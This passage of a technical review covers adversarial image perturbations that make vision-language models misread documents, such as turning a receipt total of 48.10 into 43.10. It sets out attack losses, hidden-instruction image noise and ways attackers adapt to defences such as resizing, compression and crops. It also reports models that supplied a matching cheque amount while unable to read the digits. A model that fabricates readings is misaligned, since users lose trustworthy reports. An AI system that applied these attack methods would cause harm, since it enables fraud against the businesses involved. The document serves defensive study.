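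In one successful case, the model was asked for all the text in a screenshot of Python code. It transcribed the clean image correctly, but for the attacked image it described a web browser and included the attacker's address. This counts as a target hit, but most of the correct transcription was gone. In another case, the attacker wanted the model to respond to a scanned shipping bill by requesting a card number. The model instead described a payment receipt with bank details that were not on the page, and misread "Zertron" as "ZTEHAN".

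The 0.030% rate applies to this attack and is not a limit on what attackers can do. As the paper explains, the second step loses much of the detail about the phrase. Wang and colleagues optimised each image directly on the model they attacked, and forced it to produce exact sentences about 90% of the time. The scores treat each answer as a whole, so they don't show which parts survived. But they do show why the number of changed answers is a poor measure of the attacker's control over the output. The looping and truncated transcriptions that Sun and colleagues obtained from DeepSeek-OCR, for example, are uncontrolled changes.

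### Protecting the rest of the output

Some attacks on photographs explicitly aim to hide one object and leave the rest of the description intact. In VIP, the attacker draws a box around the object and lowers

L = Σⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ + λ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖

where j runs over the patches in the box and i over all patches, with attention weights aᵢⱼ and value vectors vⱼ as before. The sum also runs over the chosen layers and attention heads. Lowering L reduces how much information from the box reaches the rest of the encoder. The box appears only in the loss, because the algorithm has no pixel mask and the main tests set no limit on the change to each pixel.

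The models had originally found the object in all 1,000 photographs. After the attack, LLaVA found it in only 1.7% of them, BLIP2-T5 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say the attack preserves the rest of the image's meaning, but their evidence is weak. They compared captions from before and after the attack on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. By one measure, the average was 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two. The boxes covered over 60% of the image on average, so the captions ought to change considerably, and a single similarity score can't separate that intended change from unintended ones.

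Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, measure what remains more directly, as the share of objects in the original caption that the new caption still mentions. Their own attack makes the patches in the box resemble the background and adds a penalty for any change to the encoder's representation of the background itself. They compared it with VIP and with simply masking out the box on three models and two sets of photographs:

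| Method | Target object missing from the caption | Original objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Masking out the box | 100% | 37–55% |
| VIP | 80–98% | 42–62% |
| Guesmi and Shafique's attack | 89–98% | 77–86% |

Masking out the box changes no pixels outside it, yet the captions lost about half or more of their objects. Models also reported objects that were not there. In one example, they described dogs or cows after the experimenters had hidden some chickens. Adding the background penalty worked much better, and Guesmi and Shafique report that removing it made preservation worse.

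The exact percentages need some caution. The preservation score counts the hidden object among those that should remain, so a caption with four objects can score at most 75% after a perfect attack. In all but one row of the main results, the preservation score and the rate of invented objects add up to exactly 1, although their definitions don't require this. The attack is also allowed to change each pixel by up to about 51 levels, far more than most attacks on text allow.

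These studies concern objects in photographs, and a caption can leave out a background object without being wrong. A transcription has to include every word. Still, an attacker could build the same kind of protection into a loss for the receipt:

L = −log P(43.10) − λ Σₖ log P(original value of field k)

Here k runs over the restaurant, the date and the tax, and λ sets how much weight the loss gives to preserving them. This loss needs no pixel mask, and in principle changes outside the text region could help by cancelling the side effects of changes within it. But the loss protects only the fields it includes, and one perturbation can have very different effects on several questions about the same document.

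### Small changes across the whole image

A whole-image attack can also produce chosen content with very small pixel changes. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) make a model report the content of a second image while changing no pixel of the first by more than 4/255. They use the model's gradients to move each visual token towards the token in the same position in the second image. For Qwen3-VL, they do this for all four sets of visual features that reach the language model.

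They tested the attack on 469 pairs of photographs. Complete success required the model to name the new object, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was there:

| Budget | Confirmed the new object | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

In many of the other cases, the model reported both objects or mixed the two scenes. Even when an attack fully succeeded, details of the original could remain. In one example, an attack replaced a dog with a cat but left the cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original scene.

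Nothing in the loss preserves the steps, even though the result looks like a precise replacement. The attack pushes every token towards the second image, so the background survives only where the attack failed to replace it. The experiment shows that an attacker can often obtain a chosen object, but not that everything else stays the same. A single language model judged all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

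One question isn't enough to establish a target hit. In the same study, when Zhang and colleagues optimised the image for the answer to a single question, complete success stayed at about 24% even at 16/255. The model often named the new object when asked that question but still said the original was present. On a receipt, a model might likewise answer 43.10 when asked for the total but write 48.10 in a full transcription.

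Matching tokens could in principle be selective if the second image were the same receipt with a different total. Tokens away from the total would then start close to their targets, and the loss would penalise any disturbance to them. But the loss would give the total very little weight. Suppose the total occupies 3 of the receipt's 11,750 tokens, and these have a similarity of 0.8 to their targets while all the others start at 1. The average similarity is already 0.99995, so matching the three perfectly would raise it by only 0.00005. Lowering the similarity of every other token by 0.0001 would more than cancel this gain. The attacker would probably have to give the total's tokens much more weight.

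## Defences and their limits

To put a false amount such as 43.10 into an expense report, a perturbation has to survive image processing, change the encoder's vectors, change the model's answer and pass any later checks. A defence can stop the attack at any of these steps. A fair test lets the attacker adapt to the defence, because a perturbation computed for an undefended model may fail after almost any change to the input.

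### Ordinary damage and chosen damage

Some models read well through blur and poor lighting, which might suggest that they also resist attacks. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, measured the first ability with OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions about images that contain text. They tested 18 systems on clean images and under glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow, each at three strengths. Retention in this table is accuracy in the worst of these 15 conditions divided by clean accuracy:

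| System | Documents, receipts and signs: clean accuracy | Retention | Charts, tables and geometry: clean accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 79.1% | 0.93 | 69.7% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking mode | 79.7% | 0.88 | 78.2% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.80 | 71.8% | 0.72 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then Gemini 3 Flash | 65.2% | 0.80 | 48.8% | 0.67 |

A high score on OCR-Robust is not evidence that a model resists attacks, because the benchmark's 15 conditions are fixed and not computed against the model. Gemini kept 93% of its accuracy on documents in the worst of these conditions, but an attacker can choose the most damaging change that the perturbation budget allows. In tests by Han and colleagues, optimised noise in a watermark did far more damage than random noise of about the same strength.

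The benchmark helps estimate how much some defences reduce accuracy. In a pilot with six models and 100 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 18 kinds of image damage, with strengths matched by a measure of how different the image looks. On average, the models lost 46% of their clean accuracy with pixelation, 27% with defocus blur and 12% with Gaussian noise. A defence that blurs the image may therefore harm reading more than one that adds noise, even if both change the image's appearance equally.

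### Cleaning the image before the model reads it

JPEG compression discards faint, fine detail, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Both can destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. Han and colleagues tested shrinking on 96 document pages with 403 questions. They first used watermarks optimised at the page's original size, then watermarks optimised at several sizes at once:

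| Longest side allowed | Qwen2.5-VL, one size | Qwen2.5-VL, several sizes | InternVL2.5, one size | InternVL2.5, several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| 1,920 pixels | 25.3% | 40.9% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| 1,600 pixels | 19.6% | 22.8% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| 1,280 pixels | 16.6% | 32.9% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

The figures are attack success rates. A plain watermark succeeded on 4% to 9% of questions with Qwen and 9% to 11% with InternVL. Shrinking pages to 1,280 pixels therefore removed most of the attack's effect on Qwen, but optimising the attack for several sizes doubled the remaining effect. On InternVL, shrinking barely weakened the adapted attack, probably because the model already resizes each page to fit at most 12 tiles of 448 pixels. A page that fills three by four tiles measures 1,344 by 1,792 pixels, so a watermark that works on InternVL already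 works after a similar reduction.

These rates count only questions that the model answers correctly on the clean page at that size, so they leave out any that shrinking made unanswerable. They may also overstate how well the defence works. An attacker who knows that a service always shrinks pages to 1,280 pixels can treat the resizing as part of the model and optimise for that size alone. Pintore and colleagues did much the same when they computed gradients through each model's own resizing.

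Attackers can also account for compression. Sun and colleagues compressed every trial image as a JPEG, so any pattern their search found had already survived compression. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* tests compression against noise that carries a hidden instruction. With noise optimised on MiniGPT4-vicuna, the attack still succeeded after compression in 12% to 36% of cases on TextVQA, depending on the model, but in only 4% to 8% on the photographs of MSCOCO. These results show that compression can leave a usable attack on images with text. They don't prove that it protects text less than photographs, because the attack may work better on TextVQA even without compression.

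Purification aims to rebuild the clean image. A common method adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove all the noise. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to captioning, question answering and classification. Text is difficult to purify because the generator has to redraw whatever the noise covered. A lawn is still recognisable if the blades of grass change, but redrawing an 8 as a sharp 3 can introduce a new, convincing error. *TopoReformer* (2025) proposes a purifier specifically for OCR. It rebuilds the image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and aims to discard changes that affect only local relationships between pixels. The paper claims that this purifier also withstands adaptive attacks.

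A simpler defence is to add noise to the image without removing it afterwards. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this on the VLM LLaVA-1.5 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. In captioning, noise raised the similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, which suggests that it disrupted the perturbation more than the image content. Accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, with little loss on clean images. The improvement held when the attacker knew about the noise and optimised over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues report that it does not extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts to the whole defence.

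Confining the perturbation to the text region makes it harder to clean away. If the perturbation is in the blank background, a program can remove it by turning every nearly white pixel fully white, without changing the letters. A text-region perturbation is harder to separate from the letters because it lies on and between the strokes. Turning every pixel black or white still removes most changes of 16 grey levels from large, crisp print, which is why Song and Shmatikov's images failed on OCRopus. But in a digit only 12 pixels high, many stroke pixels are grey edges. If the cut-off is 128, a change from 120 to 136 turns such a pixel from black to white, so the attacker can reshape the digit.

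### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training tries to stop the perturbation at the encoder. At each training step, a program attacks the current model and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to give the right answer anyway:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attack on image x with prompt p and correct answer y, and E is the average over the training examples. Some methods train only the encoder this way, with a loss on its features.

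Malik and colleagues put differently trained encoders into LLaVA and attacked 500 images from TextVQA. The attacker had full access to each defended model and could change the whole image. The table gives the accuracy for four encoders:

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 42.9% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 0% |
| FARE | Object photographs (ImageNet) | 31.0% | 15.5% | 11.1% | 5.7% |
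| AdvXL-H | Web images with captions, then ImageNet | 21.0% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web images with captions | 42.3% | 32.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |

The best encoder lost almost no accuracy on clean inputs and was far more accurate than CLIP under attack, but the stronger attack still cut its accuracy by more than half.

The choice of training images seems to matter especially for text. AdvXL-H has the same web-scale training as AdvXLCLIP-H plus a further stage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by object. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA is half that of AdvXLCLIP-H, but on OKVQA, which asks general knowledge questions about photographs, it is only 7% lower. FARE shows the same pattern, with clean accuracy 28% below CLIP's on TextVQA and 11% below on the general questions of VQAv2. Training an encoder to recognise objects through noise does little to preserve the small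 differences between characters, such as an 8 and a 3.

Training the rest of the VLM on attacked images helped only when the encoder was already robust. With a smaller version of the best encoder, this training raised average accuracy on four question sets under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero. *AdPO* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which larger training perturbations improve robustness but often harm performance on clean images. Refinements of adversarial training bring smaller gains. At 8/255, the encoder in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improves average question-answering accuracy by 1.4% over FARE and 0.6% over TeCoA, another adversarially trained encoder.

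Confining an attack to one part of the image shouldn't by itself defeat a robust encoder, because adversarial training already allows changes to any part. But a confined attack may change each pixel by more, and training against changes of 4/255 offers no assurance against changes of 50/255 around one word. The TextVQA results also don't carry over directly to receipts. The CLIP encoder in these tests takes images 336 pixels wide, and the receipt's total would be illegible at that size even without an attack.

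### Reading several crops

A program can ask the model for a receipt's total several times, each time with a different crop, and accept the answer only if the readings agree. This works well against an attack from elsewhere on the page, because a crop of the receipt's last line leaves out a perturbed patch in the corner. MinerU2.5 also read attacked crops well once it had the correct regions, though Han and colleagues had aimed that attack at the layout stage.

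Here confinement favours the attacker. Every crop that contains the total also contains the perturbation around it, so the program may read 43.10 five times out of five. The crops still differ in scale and in how the digits line up with the model's patches, which may be enough to break a fragile perturbation. An attacker can prepare for this by lowering the average loss over n crops:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ L(cropⱼ(x′))

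The surrogate attack that fooled GPT-4o about text already used random crops. Cropping also removes context the model may need, such as the word TOTAL.

### When agreement is evidence

Whether two readings come from two crops or two programs, the value of their agreement depends on how often they fail together:

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong)

Suppose readers A and B each misread the attacked total on 10% of receipts, and that every wrong reading is the attacker's 43.10. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of receipts. If B also fails on 80% of the receipts that fool A, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%:

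| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both read 48.10 | 81% | 88% |
| The readers disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Both read 43.10 | 1% | 8% |
| Share of agreed totals that are wrong | 1/82 = 1.2% | 8/96 = 8.3% |

When the readers share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the total is correct. It lowers the chance of a wrong total only from 10% to 8.3%.

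Without an attacker, wrong readings would also vary more. If each misreading replaced the 8 with another digit at random, two independent readers would agree on a wrong total for only 0.11% of receipts. A targeted attack removes this protection by pushing both readers towards the same wrong value.

### A second OCR engine

The second system used to read the text should fail in different ways from the first. Another VLM of the same family is a poor choice, because perturbations can transfer between related models. Han and colleagues designed watermarks to attack one version of LLaVA. When tested on a version built on a different language model, these succeeded on 66% of questions, compared with 24% for a plain watermark. Transfer between Qwen and InternVL was much weaker. A conventional text recogniser differs even more from a VLM, but both can still fail on faint or tiny print.

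An OCR engine is more useful alongside the VLM's own reading than in place of it. In the OCR-Robust results, giving Gemini 3 Flash only the text extracted by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 lowered its accuracy on clean documents from 79.1% to 65.2%. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is also a VLM, so it may share more weaknesses with Gemini than an older kind of OCR engine would.

An OCR engine that crops each line removes most background noise but keeps nearly all of a perturbation confined to the text region. Such a perturbation may therefore fool both the engine and the VLM with the same pixels. An attacker who knows which engine is in use can optimise for this by adding the engine's loss to the VLM's. This is probably harder than fooling either one alone, because the two losses compete for the same few thousand pixels.

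### Checking the total against other fields

On the receipt, the meal costs 43.73 and the tax is 4.37, which add up to 48.10. A program that adds the two amounts would reject a total of 43.10. The more precisely an attack changes only the total, the more reliably this check catches it. To pass the check, the attacker would also have to change the price to 38.73, and Pintore and colleagues found that controlling two answers is harder than controlling one.

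The check assumes that the model reads each amount from its own place on the page. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, give reason to doubt this. A cheque states its amount once in digits and once in words, and a mismatch can be a sign of fraud. Choi and colleagues selected cheques whose two annotated amounts differed and asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for both. The table shows how often each model returned the same amount for both fields:

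| Cheques | What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124, both amounts annotated | Full cheque | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| 124, both amounts annotated | Digits blacked out when asked for the digits | 71.0% | 52.4% |
| 243, some with one annotation blank | Full cheque | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 243, some with one annotation blank | Digits from a crop, words from the full cheque | 0.4% | 1.6% |
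| 243, some with one annotation blank | Words from a crop, digits from the full cheque | 16.0% | 15.2% |

When the digits were hidden but the words were visible, the models often supplied a matching amount instead of reporting that they couldn't read the digits. A program that compared the two answers would have found no discrepancy. Cropping the image to the digits nearly eliminated the matches, but cropping it to the words made them more common, so reading fields separately is not a complete remedy.

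Matching answers don't prove that a model copied one field from the other. Some annotations may also be wrong, so a match could be the correct reading. Nobody attacked these images, so the rates don't predict how often an attack would pass the check. But they show that two answers from one model can agree without being independent readings.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee more independent readings. When Choi and colleagues added a picture of ten worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4.1 got both amounts right on 73.7% of cheques, up from 64.6%, but its matching answers also rose, from 2.9% to 9.5%. Claude's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 52.7%, while its matching answers fell from 7.0% to 0.4%.

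### Records and people

A card statement that shows a payment of 48.10 is stronger evidence than any second reading of the photograph, because the statement's accuracy doesn't depend on the photograph. This check works equally well whether or not the perturbation is confined to the text region. The check isn't always possible, because a cash payment may leave no record and a new supplier's invoice may have no matching purchase order.

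Human review is also a good check, because by definition an attack on text recognition doesn't stop people from reading 48.10. But a company can't have someone review every receipt, and the model's own confidence is a poor guide to which ones need review. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how confident it was and kept only the cheques for which it reported at least 90%. That left 86% of the cheques, but accuracy on the digits fell from 67.9% to 63.5%. In a separate run, applying the same cut-off to Azure OCR's confidence scores left 58% of the cheques and raised accuracy from 92.2% to 98.6%. The study did not test whether OCR confidence can detect falsely matching fields. Under attack, a VLM's confidence could be even more misleading, because minimising the usual loss for a targeted attack directly raises the probability of the false answer.

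A receipt is worth sending to a person when recognition systems read it differently, its amounts don't add up, or the payment is large. The reviewer needs the original image at a readable size, because someone who sees only the transcription cannot notice the error. The reviewer should also enter the total before seeing the model's answer.
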